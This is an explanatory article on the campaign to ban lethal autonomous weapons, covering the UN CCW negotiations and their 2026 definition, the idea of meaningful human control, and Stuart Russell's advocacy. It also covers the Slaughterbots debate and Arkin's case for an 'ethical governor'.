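# The campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons and Stuart Russell's advocacy

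## What are autonomous weapons, and how did the campaign against them begin?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A coalition of non-governmental organisations has sought a treaty against such weapons since 2012. AI researchers joined the campaign in large numbers from 2015, most visibly Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Governments have discussed these weapons, which they call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but by December 2026 they had not agreed on a treaty. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States were among the states that oppose new binding rules and consider existing law sufficient.

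### Which weapons choose their own targets

Most military drones are not autonomous in this sense. A person watches video from a remotely piloted drone, picks the target and fires. Targeting software also leaves the choice with a person, at least formally. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) classes such programs as decision-support systems, which give human planners assessments and recommendations but apply no force themselves. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) makes a similar distinction in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, giving the example of software that highlights objects in an operator's field of view but cannot act on them. This distinction becomes less clear when someone approves a long list of suggestions with no time to check them, although the weapon still needs a human order to fire.

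The US Navy brought the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against incoming missiles and aircraft, into service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to Sari, it searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input during the engagement. Older defensive weapons like this have caused comparatively little alarm. According to *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, this is because the user is close by, understands the surroundings and can switch the system off, and because the targets are simple, such as projectiles in the sky. PAX worries more about mobile weapons, swarms and AI that recognises complicated targets.

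Loitering munitions are harder to classify. They circle over an area and then dive into a target, which in some models an operator picks over a video link. The Israeli Harpy needs no such operator. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) explains that a crew can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It orbits, scans for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, build the library and set how close a match must be, but the weapon finds the particular radar that it destroys. Rafael's SPICE-250, another Israeli weapon, has a mode that compares its camera images with learned images of target types, using visual features as a proxy for the facts that make an object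 a lawful target.

### The law and the 2026 definition

Those facts matter under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars may be fought. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and forbids them to target civilians. Its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Judgments under both rules can go out of date quickly. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is back in civilian use when a weapon hits it.

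The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons. One protocol banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them, and campaigners have cited this ban ever since. Decisions need consensus, so a single government can block them. The CCW parties began with informal meetings in 2014 and moved the subject to a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

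On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a report whose paragraph 25 is the nearest thing to an agreed definition. The paragraph, quoted in Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" and "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A subparagraph excludes systems that attack only a target, or a specific group of targets, that people have chosen. The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in a United Nations transcript of the final day that a particular formation identified by the attackers would count as such a group, but a whole category of targets from which the machine selects would not. On that reading, paragraph 25 does not cover a missile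 fired at one chosen tank, but it does cover a munition that searches for any hostile radar, if its strike can kill. It would seem to cover Phalanx too, since Phalanx can shoot down crewed aircraft. Being covered does not make a weapon illegal, because the paragraph only defines what the other provisions are about.

Sari has two objections to the wording. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, so a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery was excluded, because the battery can fire without the data. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may analyse the data and a third unit may fire, and these roles can change from one engagement to the next. Nobody could then say in advance which machines make up the autonomous weapon.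 The chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms they understood differently, but Sari doubts this.

The words "capable of" broaden the definition further. Read literally, they cover any sensor that could feed data to an autonomous attack, whether or not anyone intends to use it that way. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, must review the legality of new weapons under Article 36, and Sari asks whether they would now have to review equipment that is not a weapon. The chair's recorded understanding partly confirms this breadth by making capability decisive. The chair noted that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. That choice makes sense because a government could otherwise exclude a weapon from the definition by calling its autonomous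 mode secondary. Sari concedes that breadth is not necessarily a flaw. Treaty drafters could probably fix the problem with components, but they would have to reopen a sentence that states spent three years on.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners have focused less on defining the machine than on what a person must do. In April 2013 Article 36, a British organisation named after the weapons-review rule, proposed that every individual attack should be under "meaningful human control". It specified individual attacks because commanders have to apply IHL to each attack in its own circumstances. If a weapon roams for days, one "attack" can come to include many strikes that nobody has considered. Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015) lists factors that weaken control: a longer operating time, a wider area, broader indicators for recognising a target, and more people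 and objects nearby that match those indicators.

Suppose a commander wants to send a radar-hunting munition against an air-defence battery outside a town. To meet Article 36's standard, the commander would need to know which signals trigger the weapon and whether anything else in the area, such as an airport radar, emits similar ones. The search area would have to be small enough, and the flight time short enough, for this information to stay accurate until impact. Only then could the commander judge whether the strike was useful, necessary, lawful and morally acceptable, and what risk it posed to civilians. An order to hunt radars across a province for a day would not meet the standard. Article 36 thought it would be very hard to show meaningful control over any fully autonomous system, and expected the principle to lead to a prohibition.

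The phrase caught on quickly. At the first CCW meeting, in May 2014, most of the states that spoke stressed human control over targeting, and Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, called this the main point of common ground. But the agreement was limited. The United States spoke of "appropriate" levels of human judgment throughout a weapon's development and use, which allows decisions made long before a battle to count. Human Rights Watch told the 2015 meeting that any state requiring meaningful human control was already supporting a ban, even if unknowingly.

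These readings still differed widely in 2026. At the last GGE session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh wanted people to determine the specific targets, not just a category. Türkiye said for the record that the references to control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase of use. A week later, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form, while Austria said that humans must always remain in control.

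Governments disagree about the concept for reasons beyond its vagueness. Sari pointed out for the Lieber Institute that a weapon that selects its own target can confirm what it is about to hit only after launch. No such weapon is lawful if a human must personally make every legal assessment, but many could be if a human must only be answerable for the assessments. Each government's interpretation therefore affects which weapons it may keep. Article 36 observed in 2015 that a state's view of the concept probably depended on whether it wanted to develop fully autonomous weapons.

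### How the campaign began

Academics started the organised opposition. In 2009 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, the German physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which has no connection with the Red Cross. Its concerns went beyond protecting civilians. ICRAC (2015) warned that autonomous weapons would spread rapidly, interact unpredictably with one another and feed arms races. It also urged states to discuss "sub-lethal" weapons and to consider how their use in policing and border control would affect human rights.

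Human Rights Watch, which had helped to win the 1997 landmine treaty, brought the issue to a much wider public. In November 2012 it published *Losing Humanity* with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. Wareham calls it the first in-depth report on the subject by a non-profit organisation. It concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality, that they would lack the compassion which sometimes stops a soldier from killing, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they caused. It asked states to prohibit their development, production and use through a treaty and national laws. These findings were forecasts, as *Losing Humanity* treated Phalanx and similar guns as precursors to fully autonomous weapons. Most delegations in 2014 still regarded LAWS as weapons of the future. The proposed ban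 was therefore preemptive, and the case for it rested partly on a guess about what computers would never do well.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London in April 2013. Human Rights Watch and ICRAC were among its founders, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated it.

On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robots" to the UN Human Rights Council. He was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who reports on unlawful killings. Heyns accepted that such machines might save lives in some circumstances. He urged each state to declare a moratorium, rather than a ban, on testing, producing, acquiring and using them until governments had agreed on a framework. A moratorium was easier to support than a ban because it left the final decision open. Ronald Arkin, an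 American roboticist who believed that robots might one day behave better than soldiers, told the 2014 meeting that a ban would be premature but a moratorium sensible.

Twenty states responded to Heyns in the Human Rights Council, and several, including France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States, wanted the CCW to take up the matter. It did so on 15 November 2013, a year after *Losing Humanity*. Wareham counted 44 states that had spoken publicly about these weapons for the first time that year. Eighty-six governments attended the May 2014 meeting, where Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. No government openly said it was developing fully autonomous weapons.

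### From a ban to a treaty of prohibitions and restrictions

The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has grown to more than 300 organisations. Nicole van Rooijen later became its executive director. Its demands have also changed. In 2015 Human Rights Watch wanted a sixth CCW protocol banning fully autonomous weapons and said that only "a comprehensive, preemptive prohibition" would do. But it also noticed that no government would admit to wanting such weapons. According to Article 36, Britain and France told the CCW meeting that year that they did not intend to acquire them. A narrow ban might therefore have required no government to give anything up, while still allowing weapons that choose targets within limits set by humans.

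In 2019 the campaign published an outline for a treaty that combined a general duty to keep meaningful human control with prohibitions on some systems and positive obligations for the rest. Stop Killer Robots has since asked for "prohibitions and positive obligations" covering a wide range of systems, and wants the word "lethal" dropped. Diplomats call banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the others a two-tier approach. Under the ICRC's proposals of August 2026, such a treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles.

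Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015, but its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called for a legally binding instrument to "govern the use" of them. This broader demand has attracted far more governments than the five that wanted a ban in 2014. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text.

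## What did Stuart Russell and other AI researchers do, and why?

Human Rights Watch wrote to Stuart Russell in February 2013, two months before the campaign's launch, to ask for his support. Russell had co-written the leading textbook on artificial intelligence and spent more than a decade working on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty. He also belonged to Human Rights Watch's Northern California committee. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) he recalls that the letter puzzled him. He suggested starting with a professional code that would forbid computer scientists to design algorithms that can decide to kill people. He later addressed the UN several times, led a delegation of scientists to the White House and helped make a film. During this work he came to disagree with the campaign about which argument mattered most.

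### What Russell told the UN

Russell first addressed the CCW on 13 April 2015, as an invited technical expert. He wanted to clarify what "autonomy" meant, because some delegations treated it as something mysterious that required learning or even self-awareness. Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word for systems that could "understand higher-level intent and direction", and said none existed.

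Russell compared an autonomous weapon to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but it soon reaches positions nobody has seen before and chooses for itself which pieces to take. In *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Russell (2019) applied the same idea to weapons, asking whether an algorithm rather than a person picks the specific targets after launch. He has not always drawn the line in the same place. His 2019 definition covers only human targets, and he calls antimissile systems autonomous but not lethal. Yet in 2015 he told Popular Science, for *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, that Israel's Harop, which hunts radars, seemed to cross the line.

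Russell disagreed with his allies about how soon fully autonomous weapons could be built. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates said they might arrive in 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said 18 months at most. Small quadcopters could already fly in formation through windows, self-driving cars could track pedestrians on video, and robots could map the inside of a building. He thought a weapon would be easier to build than a self-driving car, which must hardly ever fail. He argued that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, which can send three if it wants better odds. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. But jamming that stops one would probably stop all three, and if some of the failures are attacks on the wrong person, sending three makes those more likely too.

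A member of ICRAC who heard the speech reported in The New Atlantis (2015) that Russell had frightened the diplomats. He told them that a humanoid robot like the one in the *Terminator* films would be slow and ineffective compared with what engineers could soon build, and that a gram of shaped explosive could pierce a skull. He also asked them to look beyond the next generation of weapons and consider where an arms race would end. According to Wareham, Russell said that AI researchers were still deciding on their position and would risk their reputation by staying silent.

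Russell returned in November 2017 for the first meeting of the GGE. Acheson (2017), in *Confronting reality*, reports that Russell thought it was clearly feasible to build autonomous weapons but not to make them comply with IHL, and that compliance alone would not justify them. When Russia objected that such weapons were a long way off, the panel replied that this was true only of weapons that could comply with the law, and that crude versions that attacked a single category of person could be ready at once. Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought inspectors could verify a ban with industry's help, as they do for chemical weapons, but conceded that misuse of a deployed weapon would be harder to prove because someone could override its algorithms. Sean Legassick of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was on the same panel and, according to Wareham, affirmed the company's support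 for a ban.

### From accidental targeting to mass destruction

In its 2013 letter, Human Rights Watch warned that a robot might shoot children playing with toy guns. Russell now calls this focus on accidental targeting "a strategic mistake". Machines get better at recognising things, so an objection based on their errors weakens every year. It also let the American and British delegations reply that accurate machines would spare civilians. Russell (2016) answered in *Robots in war* that this reply assumes armies would use autonomous weapons on the same occasions, and against the same people, as they now use soldiers. He compared this to assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they had once used spears.

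Russell also had a tactical reason. He did not expect moral appeals to move governments that distrusted one another's morals, so he appealed to their own security. If one person can direct only a few weapons at a time, an attacker who wants to launch a million of them needs an army of operators, along with bases, doctors and supply lines. A million Kalashnikovs need a million soldiers for the same reason. Autonomous weapons don't need anyone to supervise each attack, so the number an attacker can launch depends on how many it can buy and transport. A weapon that has to kill only one person at close range can be small and cheap to manufacture. A handful of people could therefore kill as many as a nuclear bomb does, and Russell concludes that such weapons would be weapons of mass destruction.

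Russell thinks autonomous weapons would be more tempting to use than nuclear weapons. They leave buildings standing, and an attacker could program them to kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or the members of one ethnic group. An attack can also grow gradually from a hundred deaths to a hundred thousand, with no obvious threshold to stop at.

In 2015 Russell suggested that an arms race might eventually bring the price of an autonomous weapon down to $10. In 2019 he estimated that one container truck could carry roughly a million weapons, with two or three operators. At that price, the truckload would cost $10 million. If half the weapons each killed one person, 500,000 people would die, at $20 per death.

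The price depends on mass production on a scale that so far only phones and similar goods have reached. The success rate of one half, which is not Russell's figure, depends on defences mostly failing and on the weapons not all chasing the same people. A truck that carries about 25 tonnes could hold a million weapons only if each weighed no more than 25 grams, including the three grams of explosive that Russell mentions in his 2022 essay. Hobby quadcopters of that weight fly for just a few minutes, so the truck would have to park close to the victims, and most people indoors would be hard to reach. A state could avoid these limits by using larger drones and more trucks. Autonomy still lets a few people launch a great many weapons, but the figure of a million per truck looks optimistic.

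Russell modeled his campaign on the one against biological weapons. American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson in 1966 that such weapons would become a cheap means of mass extermination. President Nixon, persuaded that they would reduce American security, renounced them in 1969, and an international ban followed. In April 2016, 41 leading American AI researchers wrote to President Obama about autonomous weapons. But the comparison with biological weapons had little effect on the governments it was meant to persuade. After his 2015 speech, Russell was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but unpopular with the Americans and the British, who, he suspects, wanted to keep their lead over any enemy that developed autonomous weapons. Nixon's generals could do without biological weapons because they had nuclear ones, but generals may expect much more from autonomous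 weapons.

### The 2015 open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers and entrepreneurs, including Elon Musk, to Puerto Rico, where Heather Roff of ICRAC spoke about autonomous weapons. On 28 July 2015 FLI published an open letter at the main international AI conference, in Buenos Aires.

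The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) said that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". It argued that because they needed no rare materials, every significant military power would mass-produce them once one had started, and they would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. It called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The letter acknowledged that replacing soldiers with machines might save the owner's troops but would also make it easier to go to war. It did not try to settle that debate, because it considered the key question to be whether to start an arms race at all. Its signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

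More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed by January 2016, and 4,667 had signed by the time of Russell's 2022 essay. Other signatories included Stephen Hawking, Noam Chomsky and Steve Wozniak. FLI's page lists 34,378 names in all.

The letter compared AI researchers to chemists and biologists, most of whom don't want to build weapons and have broadly supported the treaties against them. The signatories also worried that colleagues who did build AI weapons might provoke a public backlash against the whole field. Chemistry is good evidence that a science can survive a weapons ban, but it is weaker evidence that a ban on AI weapons could be enforced. If the weapons need no rare materials, they are likely to spread, and a treaty would be harder to enforce because inspectors would have little to track. Russell accepts that limiting their spread would bring "unique challenges", and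 relies on industry to help as chemical companies have done.

The letter drew criticism within days. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* reports the technology journalist Evan Ackerman's argument that nobody could stop armed robots from arriving and that the better question was whether they might behave better than armed humans. The philosopher Jai Galliott called the letter "misguided" and "reckless". Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who had helped to publish the letter, replied in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, quoting the letter's call for a ban on "offensive" weapons. Such a ban would not cover ships' defensive guns, but governments often disagree about which weapons are defensive.

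### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

Russell concluded that slide presentations would not win the argument, and that the press made the weapons look like fantasy by illustrating stories about them with Terminators. He made *Slaughterbots*, a film just under eight minutes long, with FLI's money and a British effects company. As Crowder (2017) describes it, the head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, goes on stage to demonstrate a tiny drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive. News reports of unexplained massacres follow, and the victims include members of the US Congress and university students. Russell then appears as himself and warns that the window for action "is closing fast" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2017).

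The film premiered at a campaign event during the November 2017 GGE meeting and drew more than two million views within weeks. According to Russell, many AI researchers thought the salesman's presentation was real, while the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why the meeting was discussing science fiction. FLI released a sequel, *if human: kill()*, before the CCW's review conference in December 2021. CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* (2021) records that Russell joined a panel discussion about the sequel.

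Paul Scharre wrote the best-known criticism of the film. He had led the Pentagon working group behind the American policy on autonomous weapons and had spoken on a panel with Russell in April 2015. When he wrote the criticism, he worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he called the film effective propaganda but a failure as an argument. He agreed that the technology existed but, in passages quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), objected to four assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise huge coordinated attacks. He pointed out that the United States was already working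 on ways to shoot down, jam and net small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also thought a ban would not keep crude weapons from terrorists, because anyone could already buy a hobby drone and adapt it.

Russell and three colleagues from FLI, including the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, replied point by point in the same magazine. Scharre responded, in an extract published by CNAS (2018), that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how governments and other institutions would react. This seems right, and it makes the dispute hard to settle with engineering evidence. On hobby drones, Russell told a Dutch parliamentary committee in January 2019 that a treaty would stop large-scale manufacture, leaving only a manageable threat from home-made weapons. He also wanted countries to make developing defences against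 swarms a high priority. On that view, Scharre's point about hobby drones does not count against a ban, since a terrorist with a workshop can make dozens of weapons but not a million. Chicken wire is a weaker answer, because few cities could cover their streets with it.

Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, predicted more frequent, larger and more autonomous drone attacks by armed groups, but doubted that they would cause mass destruction. He cited an attack by 13 home-made drones on a Russian air base in Syria. The war in Ukraine has since provided some evidence for both sides. DSHR (2024) judged that the war had not yet produced slaughterbots but had cut the cost of a precision strike by a factor of 10 to 100, putting such strikes within reach of armed groups and even individuals. *Moving Targets*, a study published by West Point's Combating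 Terrorism Center in July 2025, called cheap drones a rapidly growing terrorist threat. However, most of the small drones used in Ukraine had pilots, so their success confirms that drones can be cheap and deadly but is little evidence of what happens when one person can launch thousands. *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* suggests that states have more reason than terrorists to want a container full of drones, because a state could use it to threaten a large part of a city, while a terrorist can more easily drive a truck into a crowd.

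If mass destruction is the main danger, a treaty need not cover every autonomous weapon. In late 2019, supporters and opponents of a ban met at Tegmark's house in Boston and discussed a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, which would ban small anti-personnel weapons but let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks, submarines and aircraft. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Russell considers such a deal better than nothing, but he fears that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller weapons. His objection is partly moral, although he had set out to persuade governments without relying on morality.

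### Letters, boycotts and company promises

In August 2017 more than a hundred founders and heads of robotics and AI companies, including Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, wrote to the CCW. The GGE should have held its first meeting that week, but the CCW's president had cancelled it because governments, above all Brazil, had not paid their dues. The founders asked the diplomats to find a way to protect everyone from these weapons. Newspapers reported this as a demand for a ban, though the letter did not explicitly call for one, as Freitas-Groff (2017) noted in *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?*

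Researchers then turned to institutions they could influence directly. In early 2018 the South Korean university KAIST opened a research centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Walsh organised a boycott by more than 50 researchers from some 30 countries, who said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until it promised not to develop weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST's president gave that assurance and said the university had never intended to build such weapons. The researchers called off the boycott within days. They succeeded quickly because KAIST needed their cooperation and lost little by agreeing.

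That July FLI published a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals signed it at its launch, including DeepMind and its founders. The signatories were committing themselves as well as asking governments to act, but nobody could enforce the pledge.

Google's staff were meanwhile protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. Maven was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, but thousands of employees signed a letter saying Google should not be in the business of war. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. The Pentagon continued Maven with other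 contractors.

Google dropped that commitment in February 2025, so its principles no longer ruled out building autonomous weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind and a signatory of the 2018 pledge, co-wrote the blog post about the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security.

Anthropic, another AI company, came into more direct conflict with the Pentagon when it sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different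 law, by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. A company that limits the military use of its products may therefore lose government business to competitors that don't. A treaty would reduce that pressure, at least between companies in the countries that joined it.

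### The link to wider AI risk

Russell is also well known for warning that people might lose control of highly capable AI. He defended that concern against the AI researcher Oren Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that a machine pursuing a fixed objective could do great harm if people specified it badly. He proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so let people switch them off. His four BBC Reith Lectures of 2021 covered both loss of control and autonomous weapons, with one lecture devoted to warfare.

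The two dangers are largely separate. A loss of control involves machines doing things nobody wanted, whereas the swarm in Russell's weapons argument follows its owner's orders. Someone who finds the first danger far-fetched can still accept the second. Russell connected them in Geneva in 2015, when he asked whether people unsure of controlling AI in the long run should start by arming it. He also complained that talk of a conscious, malicious Skynet, the software in the *Terminator* films, misled the public about autonomous weapons.

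FLI, which later organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, has put more emphasis on the connection. Aguirre, one of its founders, has argued that a weapons treaty would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Both problems involve rival states that may neglect safety because they fear coming second, and systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, especially when they interact with each other. Most civilian bodies that write rules for AI leave out military uses to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the disputes that would matter most in a race between great powers. Aguirre thought autonomous weapons were a good place to start, because the public disliked them and most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them.

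Some people who share FLI's worries about AI doubt that a ban deserves the effort. Bogosian responded to the 2017 founders' letter with a forum post urging effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, not to spend time on the cause. In a longer essay, *On AI weapons* (2019), he concluded that autonomous weapons might do more good than harm. He thought critics paid too much attention to accidents and moral dilemmas, and too little to who would control the weapons in a power struggle within a country. Freitas-Groff worried instead that the UN might reject a ban and adopt something too weak to prepare the world for dangerous AI.

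Other sceptics doubt the value of the precedent. They argue that it is not obvious anyone learned how to govern AI from the landmine treaty, and that states might find it easier to practise on civilian matters, where less is at stake. Aguirre replies that an agreement on something armies do not care about would be poor practice for the agreements that matter. But armies' interest in autonomous weapons is also a reason to expect a ban to fail, because the more useful the weapons become, the less willing armies will be to give them up.

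## Do the ethical, legal and military arguments for a ban hold up?

Russell's argument about mass killing would apply even to weapons that never misidentified anyone. The campaign's older arguments concern individual attacks: whether a machine can obey international humanitarian law, who answers for its mistakes, and whether it should decide to kill a person at all. Opponents dispute each of these points and add that armies need the weapons and that nobody could enforce a ban.

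### Can a machine apply the law?

To apply distinction, an attacker has to work out what people are doing and what they intend. A camera system can be trained to recognise a rifle, but farmers carry rifles too, and a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. Proportionality is hard to judge because the military advantage of destroying a truck depends on events elsewhere in the battle, which the weapon's sensors cannot detect. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), the ICRC told the CCW it had "serious doubts" about compliance "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

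That wording leaves room for some lawful uses. For example, a weapon that attacks warships in an empty stretch of sea would encounter few civilians it could mistake for targets or harm by accident. At the same meeting, Britain opposed any advance ban on research into autonomous weapons, according to *Battle lines drawn around the legality of 'killer robots'* (Welsh, 2015). The ICRC was not yet calling for a ban or a moratorium.

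The argument therefore supports limits on where armies may use these weapons and against what targets. Justifying a permanent ban on the same grounds would require showing that no future machine will be good enough, which nobody can do. But good test results would not prove that a machine is good enough either, because an enemy has good reason to fool the software, for instance by making its vehicles look civilian.

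In his 2013 report, Heyns raised the opposite possibility, that armies might have a duty to use machines if the machines complied with the law better than people. Andrew Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that some experts now make a similar argument. They want future weapons to carry AI because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. This benefit does not require a machine to choose targets. A person could fire a shell at a tank, and the shell could cancel the strike if its camera detected a bus there instead.

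### Arkin's case for better-behaved robots

Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech compares robots with the soldiers they would replace. His *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* relies heavily on a survey that a US Army medical team conducted in Iraq in August and September 2006. The survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*.

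| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

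About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property when it wasn't necessary. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating people.

Arkin expects robots to do better for several reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It feels no anger or fear. It could have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources before firing. It could also avoid the human habit of twisting new evidence to fit existing beliefs, which Arkin thinks contributed to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes,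 and its presence might deter them.

The survey is good evidence that soldiers under stress behave badly, but most of its questions concern attitudes, beatings and property rather than unlawful shootings. Comparing robots with frightened infantry also exaggerates the robots' advantage, because the pilot of a remote drone is not in danger either and can hold fire just as easily, although Arkin notes that such pilots have also committed abuses. A robot with a camera could report crimes without being armed. The army looked to training instead, and Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, explains that commanders had requested the ethics questions in order to improve it.

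Arkin's laboratory also built a prototype "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that fires, and it blocks the attack unless the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition applies and at least one order requires the attack. If these conditions are met, it searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to bystanders. A table sets how much harm is tolerable at each of five levels of military necessity. Level 2, for example, allows low collateral damage but not medium.

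In one simulation, a drone finds an enemy convoy in an area where it has permission to attack. A hospital stands to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The drone has identified the convoy with confidence, no prohibition applies and it is under orders to engage enemy convoys, so the governor chooses a weapon. It starts with the most effective one, a guided bomb with a 90% chance of success, compared with 20% for a missile. It rejects release points from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building, then finds one that spares both and permits the attack, even though the people in the taxi might die. In another simulation, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a rule forbids strikes near cultural landmarks, which include cemeteries.

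The programmers had supplied the hard parts by giving the governor invented figures for how far each blast would reach and setting how much the convoy mattered. They also assumed the drone could identify its targets accurately. A drone that wrongly classifies an ambulance as an armoured car with 95% certainty will still pass the certainty threshold. The cemetery rule is also cruder than the law, under which cultural property can lose its protection if an enemy uses it for military purposes.

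Arkin acknowledges much of this. He lists telling combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems" that remain, and considers it too early to say whether the project will succeed. This fits his preference for a moratorium over a ban. A moratorium would keep the weapons off the battlefield until someone had shown that they behaved better than soldiers, whereas a permanent ban would still apply after that.

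### Who answers for an unlawful killing?

Robert Sparrow, who later co-founded ICRAC, described the responsibility gap in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could make unexpected choices, the commander neither ordered the attack nor could have predicted it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and that using such a weapon would therefore be wrong.

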